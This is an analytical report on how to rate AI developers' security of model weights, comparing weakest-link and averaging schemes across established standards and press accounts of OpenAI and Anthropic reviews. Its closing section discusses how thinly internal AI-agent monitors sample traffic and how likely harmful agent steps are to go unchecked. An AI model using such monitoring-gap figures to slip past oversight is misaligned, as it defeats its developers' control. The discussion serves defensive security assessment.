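*SL5 Standard for AI Security* suggests sending out less, for example by removing a model's written reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media, which the cap doesn't cover, so their safety depends on the encryption and on whoever carries them. The draft also says that limiting output works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that must cross the boundary. RAND warns that this approach may become impractical if much smaller models become dangerous.

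Even with these weaknesses, the cap can make up for some missing controls. If it means a theft would take two years, a gap in the login rules is less urgent, because the developer has time to find the intruder and the model may be out of date before the theft is complete. If the theft would take only two months, the developer would need to be confident of noticing it quickly.

### Credit within a route

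Suppose the network and the data center building are separate routes to the weights, and every layer independently fails 10 percent of the time. One developer has four layers on the network and one on the building, while another has two on each. A count of layers favors the first developer, five to four, but its chance of losing the weights by at least one route is 10 percent, compared with 2 percent for the second.

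The first developer could drop one of its four network layers and its risk would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The other three layers make up for the loss, so failing the developer over that gap would be too harsh. If it dropped its only layer of building security, anyone could walk in and take the weights, and the four network layers would not stop them. Averaging the two routes would hide this vulnerability.

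An assessor who gives credit for the remaining layers needs evidence that they are independent. The developer could show which accounts, suppliers, software and staff each layer depends on, and what happened when a red team attacked several layers in sequence with the same tools. Without that evidence, it would be safer to count layers that share a login service as one layer. A developer that can show three independent layers on its network has a good case for leniency about a gap in a fourth network layer, but not about a gap in physical security, such as an unlocked door at the data center.

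## How established security standards combine partial results

Security standards and ratings differ in how much a single gap counts. FIPS 140-3 and IEC 62443 do not let a strong result in one area make up for a weak one elsewhere. RAND names both as examples of the more prescriptive kind of framework that its benchmarks resemble. Two well-known public ratings, the SSL Labs grade for websites and the OpenSSF Scorecard for open-source software, average their results, though SSL Labs overrides the average when it finds certain flaws.

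### FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the devices and programs that hold secret keys and use them to encrypt data. It has four security levels. According to SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained*, a vendor's guide, every module must address 11 areas, including physical security, authentication and self-tests, and its level in any one area can differ from its overall level.

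The overall level is the lowest level the module reaches in any area that applies to it. A module with Level 3 in ten areas and Level 2 in physical security is a Level 2 module, although its average is 2.9. If the manufacturer raised the ten Level 3 areas to Level 4, the average would rise to 3.8 but the overall level would stay at 2. The public list of validated modules also shows buyers the areas where a module's level differs from its overall level.

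This strictness suits a device that exists to keep a key secret. A Level 4 module must detect attacks that change its voltage or temperature and erase its secrets immediately if someone tries to break in, but these protections don't help if a thief can read the key through a badly designed login.

NIST, the US standards agency, has also considered a fixed cap. Its *FIPS 140-3, Revised DRAFT Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2009) would have limited software-only modules to Level 2 overall, however well they did in other areas. A likely reason is that software can't control the machine it runs on. The number of levels also changed between drafts, from five in 2007 back to four in 2009.

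### The Essential Eight

Australia has scored whole organizations by their lowest result and published the outcomes, so the gap between weakest-link and aggregate scores can be measured. The Essential Eight are security strategies from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's electronic intelligence agency, each with maturity levels from 0 to 3. An organization reaches a level on a strategy by implementing all the controls ASD recommends for that level, or others that protect equally well. Its overall level is that of its least mature strategy, so an organization at Level 3 on seven strategies and Level 0 on the eighth is at Level 0 overall, while its average is about 2.6.

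ASD's reason is that the strategies complement each other and together cover a range of threats. ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025) reports a survey answered by 180 government bodies, 94 percent of those asked. The table shows the percentage of bodies that reached Level 2 or higher in the financial years ending in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Its averages are simple means of the eight published figures.

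| Strategy | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting macros (small programs inside Office documents) | 64 | 68 | 81 |
| Regular backups | 70 | 59 | 67 |
| Updating operating systems | 46 | 51 | 62 |
| Updating applications | 44 | 45 | 56 |
| Switching off risky application features | 48 | 37 | 49 |
| Letting only approved programs run | 57 | 36 | 48 |
| Restricting administrator accounts | 40 | 31 | 46 |
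| Multi-factor authentication | 54 | 23 | 34 |
| **Average of the eight** | 53 | 44 | 55 |
| **Level 2 overall** | 25 | 15 | 22 |

In 2025 the average was two and a half times the overall figure. The average also rose slightly between 2023 and 2025, while the overall share fell.

ASD attributes the fall mainly to its tightening of Level 2 in November 2023. Until then, agencies could count security questions or biometrics as a second proof of identity. The new version required login methods that resist phishing, and the share of agencies at Level 2 for multi-factor authentication dropped from 54 to 23 percent in a year. The fall in the overall figure therefore partly reflects a stricter test, and does not by itself show that agencies became much easier to attack.

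The strict rule fails an agency for a single weakness, yet 22 percent of agencies reached Level 2 on all eight strategies. If results on the strategies were unrelated, fewer than 1 percent would have. The share was higher because good results cluster in the same agencies. About two thirds of the agencies with Level 2 authentication also had Level 2 on the other seven strategies.

Agencies that missed Level 2 overall had reached it on an average of only 3.4 of the eight strategies. Some came close, but the published shares imply that at most about 30 percent of all agencies missed exactly one strategy, because each of those agencies would have needed Level 2 on the other seven. Allowing one miss would therefore have raised the pass rate from 22 percent to no more than about 52 percent. Most failures were not near misses, so the lowest-result rule was less harsh than the difference between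 22 and 55 percent suggests.

Agencies reported all of these results themselves, but ASD also scans their internet-facing systems every quarter and finds a similar gap. In May 2025, 85 percent of government email domains had effective security settings, but only 52 percent of agencies had them on at least 90 percent of their domains. For website encryption, the figures were 32 percent of servers and 4 percent of agencies.

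In the survey, 59 percent of agencies said old equipment had affected their ability to implement the strategies, and they most often attributed this to a lack of dedicated funding or of a workable replacement. This helps explain why so many agencies score badly under the lowest-result rule. It is also an argument for the rule, because ASD warns that attackers may use old systems to reach newer ones.

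Australia is now moving away from the single level. In October 2026 ASD launched a successor, ASD Essentials, but it is keeping both frameworks available during a transition. Information Age's *ASD overhauls Essential Eight with new cyber framework* (2026) reports that the new framework rates maturity separately for each area of an organization's operations, grouped by similar risk. *Essential Eight maturity ratings will not carry over* (Lisay, 2026) adds that existing ratings will not convert to the new scoring.

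The change is only weak evidence against taking the lowest result. Information Age attributes it to the growing complexity of cloud computing and AI, and to the limits of prescribing fixed technical controls. The new approach is also harder for assessors. Prins Ralston, who heads the Australian Computer Society, said the question used to be whether an organization had ticked the box and is now "whether your security actually works". Ralston thinks this is a better question but doubts that smaller companies can find people qualified to answer it. Australia's government program has just over 400 registered assessors, who work mostly for governments and large businesses.

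### IEC 62443

ISA/IEC 62443, a family of standards for industrial control systems such as those in power stations and water plants, expresses security as a vector, or ordered list, of levels instead of a single number. It defines four levels by the attacker they should stop, much as RAND does, from casual or accidental misuse at Level 1 to skilled attackers with extensive resources at Level 4. The owner divides a plant into zones and sets a target level for each zone on each of seven requirements, so each zone's vector has seven levels.

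For example, the owner of a water plant might set these targets for its control room:

| Requirement | Target | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying users and devices | 2 | 3 |
| Controlling what they may do | 2 | 2 |
| System integrity | 3 | 3 |
| Data confidentiality | 1 | 1 |
| Restricted data flow | 3 | 2 |
| Timely response to events | 2 | 2 |
| Availability of resources | 3 | 3 |

The targets and the achieved levels both average 2.3, so an assessor who averaged them would find nothing wrong. The lowest achieved level is 1, for data confidentiality, but the owner wanted no more than that because the readings from a water pump aren't secret. To find the actual shortfall, the assessor has to compare the levels line by line. It is in restricted data flow, and extra strength in identifying users doesn't make up for it.

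A vector can be as strict as the lowest-result rule without requiring the same level everywhere. However, two plants may be impossible to rank, and the reader has to know what the seven requirements mean. A plant can also look safe because its owner set the targets too low.

### SSL Labs

SSL Labs, a free service from the security company Qualys, grades how well a website encrypts its connections. Its numerical score weights the encryption protocols a server supports at 30 percent, key exchange at 30 percent and cipher strength at 40 percent. A score of 80 or more normally earns an A, but certain flaws cap the grade regardless of the score.

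Palmer (2015), in *Achieving Full Marks on Qualys SSL Labs*, describes a personal website that scored 70, 80 and 90 on the three parts. The weighted score is 0.3 × 70 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.4 × 90 = 81, just enough for an A. But the server accepted an obsolete protocol vulnerable to the POODLE attack, so SSL Labs capped the grade at C.

The cap exists because attackers can sometimes choose which encryption method a connection uses, and a strong method doesn't protect a connection that doesn't use it. A server may offer excellent encryption to modern browsers but keep a weaker method for old ones. Ristic (2015), writing about SSL Labs after researchers disclosed the Logjam attack, explained that attackers can sometimes force a connection to use the weaker method.

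SSL Labs has tried to cap grades only for weaknesses that matter. When it announced a cap of C for sites using 3DES, an aging cipher, it exempted sites that kept the cipher only as a last resort, at the end of their list of options (Ristic, 2016). A checklist that recorded only whether a server supports 3DES would have treated both kinds of site alike.

Caps also change as attacks improve. Ristic (2014), in *SSL Labs*, announced a cap of B for sites without the newer protocol TLS 1.2, which only about 20 percent of servers supported at the time. A year later the cap was C, so a website could lose two grades in that time without any change to its server.

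The choice of knock-outs depends on who will use the grade. Qualys' *Grades Calculation Process* explains that SSL Labs gives a site an F if the issuer has revoked its security certificate, and a special grade, T, if the certificate names a different site. Certificate View, another Qualys product, doesn't penalize either problem, so it can give the same server a different grade.

### OpenSSF Scorecard

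The Open Source Security Foundation's Scorecard tool automatically rates a million open-source software projects every week. Each check, such as whether a second person reviews code changes, produces a score from 0 to 10, and the total is a weighted average. The weights are 10 for critical-risk checks, 7.5 for high, 5 for medium and 2.5 for low. A low score on one check does not cap the total. US defense contractors' point scores are also weighted sums, but they have a pass mark.

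Suppose a project fails the check for dangerous patterns in its automated workflows, the only critical check in the standard set, and gets full marks on the other 17. The weights of the 18 checks add up to 105, so the project scores 10 × 95/105, or 9.0. A project that instead fails two medium checks, such as those for having a security policy and using code analysis tools, also scores 9.0. SSL Labs would probably have capped the first project's overall grade because of the dangerous workflow.

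OpenSSF warns that the aggregate score "tells you nothing about what individual behaviors a repository is or is not doing", and that scores change whenever it revises the checks. Its documentation gives a sample project a total of 7.9, but the weights now on the same page give about 5.4, perhaps because the sample is older than the weights. OpenSSF suggests that users with a specific requirement check for it directly, for instance by confirming that the project has not been abandoned.

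Scorecard's average also omits controls that the tool can't check. OpenSSF, which designed the score, strongly recommends two-factor login for maintainers, but GitHub, which hosts most of these projects, doesn't reveal who uses it. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a project would keep out a thief who had a maintainer's password.

### Whether the ratings predict breaches

Scorecard is the easiest of these schemes to test, because its scores and many software flaws are public. Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2023), in *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, compared the scores of JavaScript and Python packages with the number of flaws that outsiders had reported in them. Their models explained only 9 to 12 percent of the variation, and packages with higher total scores had more reported flaws.

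This result means that a Scorecard total shouldn't be read as a probability of being attacked. It doesn't mean that good practices cause flaws, because popular, well-run projects probably attract more people looking for mistakes, and they are better at recording the ones found.

Outside signs of bad security can predict ordinary incidents better than this. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, Liu, Sarabi and colleagues (2015) fed a statistical model 258 measurements of organizations' networks, such as misconfigured servers and spam sent from their addresses. The model caught 90 percent of the organizations that later reported an incident and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the others. If 5 percent of organizations have an incident in a given year, about a third of those flagged by such a model would have one. This supports combining many signals, since no single signal produced these predictions.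 However, the study did not test a compliance checklist, and its model learned from more than 1,000 real incidents how much weight to give each measurement.

The Essential Eight would be a better test of the lowest-result rule, but the public data are not sufficient for one. ASD handled 408 incidents that government bodies reported in 2024–25 and did not break them down by maturity level. Only 35 percent of agencies said they had reported at least half of their incidents to ASD. An agency with good monitoring might look worse than a careless one because it detected more incidents.

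By 2024, RAND had counted only one or two leaks of model weights, too few for any statistical method to choose between an average and a minimum or to determine how much each score should count in an average. There is therefore very little evidence that any of these ratings predicts weight theft, and the choice between them has to depend mostly on how theft works.

### What each scheme protects

Scorecard and SSL Labs are quick filters for people comparing many projects or websites. A rough average does little harm there, because a user who chooses an insecure library by mistake can usually replace it later. The theft of model weights cannot be undone, so a rule that may deduct only one point out of ten for a critical flaw is a poor fit.

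FIPS 140-3 protects keys, which are much more like weight files because they are also secrets that a thief can copy. But a cryptographic module has a clear boundary and is assessed in 11 areas, while RAND's SL3 benchmark has 106 entries, some of them minor, that apply to a whole company. The FIPS rule of taking the lowest result carries over better if the assessor applies it to a handful of areas that guard separate routes to the weights, and accepts equally strong substitutes within each area, as the Essential Eight does.

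The areas being scored also have to concern theft. Regular backups are one of the Essential Eight because they help an agency recover from ransomware and other attacks that destroy data. In 2025, a third of agencies missed Level 2 on backups, which would have kept their overall level below 2 even if their secrets were perfectly safe. A developer rated this way could raise its level by backing up its model weights, even though each backup is another copy that could be stolen.

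IEC 62443 avoids that mistake by letting the targets differ. The operator of a power station needs its controls to keep working and may care little about secrecy. An AI developer, by contrast, could tolerate hours of downtime much more easily than one undetected copy of its model weights, so confidentiality and restricted data flow deserve the highest targets. The assessor can still require the developer to meet every target.

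Letting developers choose their own targets would be a mistake, however. A factory's owner bears much of the loss if its machines stop, but much of the harm from stolen weights could fall on people outside the company. RAND similarly argues for shared benchmarks because one security team's idiosyncratic view could have consequences far beyond its own organization. A regulator or another outside body would have to set the minimum for each area, and developers could exceed it.

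## Developers that meet advanced controls but miss basic ones

A regulator that set a minimum for each area would soon have to judge developers that far exceed some minimums and miss others. Such a developer has an uneven profile, meaning that it meets some controls of a higher security level but misses some of a lower one. Developer B, for example, meets seven of ten SL4 controls but has a gap at SL2. The floor level gives no credit for controls above the first gap, which is far too harsh in some cases and about right in others.

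### Why basic controls lag behind

Basic controls can be harder to complete than advanced ones because they apply almost everywhere. A few engineers can install and check a hardware limit on outgoing data at one site, but a rule about software updates covers every laptop in the company. If each of 2,000 laptops has a 99.9 percent chance of being up to date, the company has two outdated laptops on average and about a 14 percent chance of having none. RAND describes SL2 as mostly applying the fundamentals "comprehensively across the board" and leaving no blind spots.

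Automation helps developers apply basic controls consistently. At SL2, a device that misses its update deadline loses access, so an outdated laptop does less harm. At SL3, the developer enforces its security policies through code wherever it can, instead of relying on staff to follow instructions. RAND illustrates the need for this with the millions of emails meant for the US military's .mil addresses that people sent to Mali's .ml addresses instead. A company may therefore follow an SL1 rule consistently only after it adds an SL3 control.

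Fear of one threat can also make a developer's security profile uneven. A developer worried about foreign spies might vet its investors and ban phones near its servers, both SL4 controls, before it has a complete list of the devices on its network, an SL2 control. Even if the worry is justified, a spy could also get in through an unlisted device.

### Starting the slow controls early

RAND advises developers to finish one security level before investing in the next, because cost and effort rise steeply with each level. The exception is a developer that must climb several levels within a few years, which may need to start early on the advanced controls that take longest to implement.

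Starting slow work for a higher security level before finishing the lower ones can save a lot of time. Suppose a developer needs a year to complete SL2, a year for SL3 and a year for most of SL4, but a suitable data center takes three years to build. The developer reaches SL4 in three years if construction starts immediately, but in five if it starts only after SL3 is complete.

Starting a data center early doesn't by itself make a developer's profile uneven, because a half-built data center doesn't meet any control. The profile becomes uneven if the building opens before the basic controls are complete. RAND's exception doesn't cover that case, since it assumes that work on the lower levels continues during construction. Nor does it justify putting off basic controls to buy an advanced product that takes only a week to install.

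The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that includes security engineers from leading AI companies, used similar reasoning in its 2026 draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. The draft starts with requirements that developers must plan years ahead:

- **Facilities:** Secure areas need an unbroken barrier of walls, floor and ceiling. Builders should include shielding against leaking electromagnetic signals from the start.
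- **Hardware:** Chipmakers take years to develop new security features, so a developer has to approach them while they are still designing the chips.
- **Staff:** The developer vets employees on a five-step scale. Only people on the top step may enter secure areas unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times.

A developer that followed only this draft could have a shielded, windowless building but no working password rules. The Task Force calls the draft a partial overlay on an existing US government catalogue of controls, and notes that SL5 also requires most of the controls in existing high-security standards.

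The Task Force wants developers to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* puts the target at three to six months and warns that, on the current path, AI may automate AI research before any company reaches SL5. Six months may be enough time to move into a finished building, but probably not to also find every stray copy of the weights, replace old login systems and get thousands of people used to new rules. A developer that wants the option of SL5 therefore has to finish most of the basic controls in advance too, even though the draft concentrates on those that are slow to implement.

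Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give similar advice about protecting research ideas in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. They recommend that organizations that may eventually need the top two levels plan now for buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks, even if full implementation is years away.

### A possible real case at Anthropic

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its own standard, which is separate from RAND's SL3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the accompanying security measures. Most followed established practice, but the company called its limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights more experimental. It expected this limit to eventually make theft very difficult, even for an attacker who had already broken into much of the company.

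The limit was still "preliminary" at the time, and Anthropic gave no figure for it. RAND's benchmarks make such a limit optional at SL3 and require one in hardware at SL4. Anthropic had also begun allowing only approved programs on its devices. RAND lists a strict version of that control at SL4, but Anthropic claimed only that its version, together with other software, blocked less sophisticated malware. Both measures look like early versions of SL4 controls.

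Anthropic's protection against insiders was more limited. ASL-3 covered threats from employees, except those who had or could request access to the systems that process the weights. RAND's SL3, by contrast, is meant to stop an insider with sensitive access. Anthropic also reported that it was still "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls".

Anthropic may have met advanced controls while missing basic ones, but the published account doesn't establish this. Anthropic did not say which controls had exceptions or how many exceptions there were, and it named no basic control that it lacked. It also met, or came close to meeting, some ordinary SL3 requirements. For example, 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security or related roles, and RAND asks for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of staff, whichever is larger.

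The case is also an argument for starting some advanced controls early. According to Anthropic, limiting outgoing data forced the company to learn how data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. A developer that finished every basic control first would have learned this later.

### Gaps that should not decide the rating

Suppose a developer meets every control through SL4 except the SL1 screen lock, and so has no floor level.

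Its other controls remove most of the danger. From SL2 up, anyone working with the weights has to authenticate again with a hardware key after a short interval, for which RAND suggests 60 seconds. A stranger who sat down at an unlocked computer could read the employee's email, but would normally need the key and a password to reach the weights. The gap is more serious if employees leave their keys plugged in and let their browsers remember passwords. It is also much more serious on an administrator's computer than on a salesperson's.

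Failing a developer for missing either of two SL2 controls is even harder to defend. One is a hidden prefix, which is secret text that the developer adds before each user's prompt and changes occasionally. It should give an attacker less control over the model's output. The other is adversarial training, in which the developer adds examples of known attacks to the training data.

RAND considers such AI-specific measures "less reliable than the majority" of its controls and expects advice about them to change rapidly. It repeats this warning at every level from SL2 to SL5, for seven entries in all. Under strict scoring, a developer that met everything else through SL4 but lacked a hidden prefix would have a floor level of SL1. That would suggest the developer could stop only amateurs, which is almost certainly false.

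Such a developer would also have later controls against similar attacks. It would limit how quickly each user can send requests, block queries that look like attempts to copy the model, and make small random changes to the model's outputs. If nobody outside the company can use the model, the prefix matters even less. Adversarial training may take longer to add, because a developer that has already trained a model without it would have to train the model further. The developer's floor level could stay at SL1 for months because it lacks a measure whose value is uncertain.

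The best argument for strictness is that every developer has a reason to call its own gaps harmless, and even an honest assessor will sometimes be wrong. Suppose each gap that an assessor excuses has an independent 3 percent chance of being an open route to the weights. The chance that at least one is an open route is then about 9 percent with three excused gaps and 46 percent with 20.

A regulator could avoid many of these decisions by making the seven AI-specific entries advisory until there is better evidence for them, while keeping the floor rule strict for everything else. Scoring the screen lock would still require judging where the gap is and what someone could reach from there.

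### When an advanced control depends on a basic one

Missing other basic controls does much more damage because advanced controls depend on them. For example, SL4's tamper-proof logs identify people by their accounts, so they rely on the SL1 rule that each person has their own account.

Suppose five researchers share an account, and someone uses it to copy the weights. The tamper-proof log proves that someone made a copy and preserves the account name and the time, but investigators still have five suspects, or more if someone outside the group stole the password. SL4 also requires an alert whenever activity doesn't match a small set of known patterns, and unusual activity is harder to spot in the combined work of five people.

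Other advanced controls also depend on basic ones. An SL4 developer continually checks every device with access for signs of a break-in, but it can't check a server that is missing from its SL2 inventory. RAND calls keeping all copies of the weights in a limited number of controlled systems "a prerequisite for many other forms of security and control".

An assessor can allow for this by counting an advanced control only if the developer also meets the basic controls it depends on. Developer B meets 36 of the 40 controls in the simplified benchmark, or 90 percent. If three of its SL4 controls depend on the SL2 control it lacks, it gets credit for only 33, or 82.5 percent. It would score below Developer A, at 75 percent, only if at least seven of the controls it meets depended on the missing one.

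This method deducts more for a shared account than for a missing screen lock without anyone having to choose weights. But someone would have to work out which controls depend on which, and RAND's benchmarks include only some of these links. The method also treats dependence as all or nothing, which is crude in cases like the partly useful log.

### Four ways to report on Developer E

The invented Developer E meets 144 of the 147 entries for SL1 through SL4, or 98 percent. It has three gaps:

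- Screens in its sales office don't lock automatically (SL1).
- It doesn't use a hidden prefix (SL2).
- The chief security officer shares an account with two deputies, who use it when the chief is traveling (SL1).

The shared account is the most dangerous gap because it lets one person approve a full copy of the weights. At SL3, copying the full weights requires approval from several people, including a senior executive. E requires two approvals, one of them from the chief. A red team finds that either deputy can approve a copy personally, approve it again through the chief's account, and take it out of the building as a routine transfer to another data center. The log would show two approvals from two accounts, as the rules require.

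An assessor could report this result in at least four ways.

| Format | Report on E | What a regulator learns | What the board learns | What an attacker learns if it is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor level alone | Below SL1 | E fails any required level | Something basic is missing | Very little about where to attack |
| Floor level with named exceptions | Below SL1 because of the shared account; otherwise SL4 with two minor exceptions | Which repair to order | The urgent repair is cheap | Exactly which account to target |
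| Vector by category | Network and other assets: below SL1; AI model resilience: SL1; all other categories: SL4 | Which areas fall short | Which teams have work to do | Which areas to investigate |
| Attacker class | Likely stops opportunists (OC2), but not insiders (OC3) | Whether the protection suits the model's risks | How serious the remaining risk is | That recruiting an insider could work |

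The floor level alone is the easiest to enforce and the least useful for deciding what to do. If E gives each deputy a separate account, it closes the route that the red team found, but its floor level stays below SL1 because of the screens in the sales office. Fixing only the screens wouldn't change the floor level either, so the report gives the board no reason to start with the separate accounts, which matter more.

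Named exceptions solve this problem, as long as the assessor can refuse them. The screens and the prefix are reasonable exceptions for E, but the shared account is not. Each exception should also state the conditions under which it holds. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend that audit findings state their assumptions explicitly and lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true. For example, the exception for the sales office would end if someone there received a computer that could reach the weights.

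A vector of scores by category, like the one in IEC 62443, shows where E is weak but can mislead readers about the consequences. RAND lists account sharing under the security of networks and other assets, so E still gets SL4 for weight security even though one deputy could take the weights. E's network score would also be the same if the unlocked screens were the only problem. A vector works better for differences the developer has chosen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that an organization might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its research ideas, and a single number would hide that choice.

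The attacker class comes closest to showing who could steal the weights, which is what people want to know. A crime syndicate would have to bribe only one of E's two deputies, and RAND gives bribery by such groups a 60 to 80 percent chance of success against an average technology company. E therefore stops OC2 attackers at most, although it has nearly all the controls for SL4. But an assessor can't derive the attacker class from the checklist. A red team had to find the route through the shared account, and a different team might have missed it.

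The most useful report for a regulator or a board would combine the named exceptions with the attacker class. The exceptions show what needs repair, and the attacker class shows how urgent the repairs are. Publishing all of this before E fixed the account would help a thief. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full reports to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. E's public summary could give the number of exceptions but not their locations.

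A summary can also leave out which controls a developer is missing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* relays that security reviews put both companies "at or just below level three" of five. A developer could be just below a level because a few screens are left unlocked or because one employee acting alone can release the weights.

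## How AI developers' weight security has been rated

The rating of "at or just below level three" became public on December 4, 2026, when the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. In *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, Faisal (2026) attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter and adds that Reuters could not independently verify the story. None of the press accounts explains how the reviewers turned their findings into a level.

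Brianna Rosen, who formerly worked for the White House National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, told the newspaper that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic disputed how the assessments had been characterized and said RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems.

The accounts also differ on the rating. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), in Hebrew, puts the companies at the third level or slightly below it, which matches Faisal. Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) puts them "below" Level 3 in the summary but "at or below" it in the article. The difference would determine whether a company complied with a law requiring SL3.

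Even the longer phrase is ambiguous. It could mean that one company is at SL3 and the other is below it, that two reviews disagreed about both companies, or that the reviewers were unsure.

### What "just below SL3" could mean

RAND's benchmark for SL3 has 106 entries, including those for SL1 and SL2. A developer could fall just short of SL3 in several ways, depending on the scoring rule.

| Rule | A developer just below SL3 | What the phrase leaves out |
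|---|---|---|
| Average | Meets 100 of 106 entries (94%) | Whether the gaps are basic or advanced |
| Pass mark of 101 | Meets 100 entries and fails by one | Which six are unmet, and why the mark is 101 |
| Floor level | SL2, with anywhere from 1 to 40 SL3 entries unmet | How many are unmet |
| Average with knock-out controls | Meets 105 entries but lacks a knock-out control | Which control it is, and how low the cap is |
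| Attacker class | Stops most crime syndicates but not a bribed engineer | How anyone tested this |

The floor level fits the phrase "just below level three" worst, because it doesn't show how close a developer is to the next level. A developer with a floor level of SL2 could meet anywhere from 62 to 99 percent of the 106 entries. A developer that met every entry except one at SL1 would have no floor level, and few people would describe it as just below level three. So the reviewers probably either tolerated some gaps or found gaps only among the SL3 entries. Or they may have judged which attackers the companies could stop, without counting controls.

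Rosen's word "fully" suggests a stricter reading, in which a company must meet every SL3 control. This doesn't contradict the reviews, because a company that meets 100 entries is at SL3 under a pass mark of 95 without being fully at SL3 in the stricter sense.

Mehta reports that Rosen's proposed improvements include isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting employees' access to sensitive information. This list doesn't show where the gaps are either, because these could be missing SL3 controls but could just as well be what a company needs to reach SL4, since Rosen was talking about defense against China.

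The reviewers could resolve much of this by publishing how many entries each company meets at SL1, SL2 and SL3. Suppose Developer F meets all 26 SL1 entries, all 40 SL2 entries and 34 of the 40 SL3 entries, while Developer G meets 25, 39 and 36. Both meet 100 of the 106 entries, for an average of 94 percent, but F has a floor level of SL2 and G has none because it misses an SL1 entry. Readers could use the three counts to work out the average, the floor level and the result under any pass mark, and a thief would learn very little about where to attack.

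Those counts would not show which attackers each company can stop. To show that, the reviewers would also have to report whether a red team had tried to steal the weights, and with what resources. They would need to give the date and the benchmark version too, since a company can fix a gap in a week.

It is also unclear which systems the reviews covered. EconoTimes points out that the level applies to the companies, while the warning about hackers concerns their AI systems. A company may keep copies of its weights in several data centers, some run by other firms. If two sites are at SL3 and a third is at SL2, the weights are only as safe as the copy at the third site, even though the sites average 2.7.

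Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that AI companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". No one could enforce a requirement to reach SL3 until all of these questions were answered.

### Judging a company from outside

Anthropic's objection is reasonable, but it counts more against a finding that a company meets all 106 entries than against a finding that it misses some. An outsider can sometimes prove that a control is missing, for instance because the company has said so or because its public systems fail a test. Proving that every entry is met is much harder.

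Suppose an outside reviewer confirms that a company meets 70 entries, finds two unmet and can't judge the other 34. The company's average could be anywhere from 66 to 98 percent, too wide a range to be useful. Under the strict rule, the two unmet entries are enough to show that the company is not at SL3. If the reviewer had found no unmet entries but still couldn't judge some, the strict result would be unknown.

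Outside reviewers using a weakest-link rating can therefore show that a company falls short of a level, but they can't confirm that it meets the level. Their lack of access is a stronger objection to the claim that Anthropic is at SL3 than to the claim that it is below SL3. It would still be a good objection to the lower rating if the reviewers had counted everything they couldn't see as unmet. In the example, that would give the company 66 percent even if its true score was 98 percent.

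A reviewer without access is also more likely to be wrong about the gaps it does find. For example, a company might have replaced an old login system months ago without announcing it. Reviewers usually address this by showing the company each finding before publication and letting it respond with evidence. As reported, Anthropic's objection was about RAND's access and did not identify a mistaken finding.

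### Anthropic's account of its own security

Anthropic described its own weight security in an appendix to its 186-page risk report, published in August 2026. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarizes that appendix. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections are meant to stop cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders, or state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic said that no frontier developer, itself included, could stop those attackers yet.

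Faisal treats Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers as a concession that supports the reviews, but only the exclusion of insiders counts against a rating of SL3. RAND assigns the most capable state attackers to higher levels, whereas SL3 is supposed to stop an employee with sensitive access. The exclusion of insiders is therefore the clearest public evidence that Anthropic falls short of SL3. Faisal and Mehta both report this exclusion, but they describe SL3 only as protection against criminals and other attackers without state backing.

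The size of the gap depends on what "sophisticated" means. The employees Anthropic excluded in May 2025 closely match RAND's SL3 insider. The gap is smaller if the August exclusion covers only insiders with unusual skill or outside help.

The appendix also lists ten controls:

- limits on how fast data can leave
- approval by two people for access to the weights
- allowing only approved programs to run
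- hardware security keys
- authorization of devices
- restrictions on where cloud data can be stored
- hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts
- separation of the network into segments
- central monitoring for unusual activity
- rejection of privileged operations from unapproved network locations

This is a strong list, and some of its entries resemble RAND's SL4 controls. But it has less than a tenth as many items as the SL3 benchmark, and all ten concern computers, accounts and networks. Anthropic may well have guards, staff vetting and supplier checks, but an assessor can't credit them or mark them as missing from this list alone.

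It is also unclear whether the listed controls match RAND's versions. RAND's SL3 requires a senior executive to approve a full copy of the weights, and Anthropic's two approvers may or may not include one. Hourly re-authentication looks much looser than the 60 seconds RAND suggests, though it may apply to different accounts.

Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls, but redacted the caveats and did not indicate which six controls had them. An assessor who ignored the caveats would score the list at 100 percent, while one who counted every control with a caveat as unmet would score it at 40 percent. Under weakest-link scoring, one serious caveat would fail the company. There are 210 ways to choose six controls from ten, so neither a thief nor a reader learns much from the number alone.

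### Controls that work only in part

The same risk report shows how much detail is lost when an assessor records a control only as met. Anthropic uses AI models to monitor its internal use of AI. According to the blog post, the monitors check all responses from some common agent programs, 25 percent of consequential actions by common coding agents, and 0.2 percent of other internal traffic in which a model uses tools.

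A checklist item on whether Anthropic monitors its internal AI use would be marked yes for all of these. If 0.2 percent of exchanges are checked and an agent takes 100 harmful steps, each sampled independently, the chance that the monitor checks at least one is about 18 percent, and it could still fail to recognize the harm.

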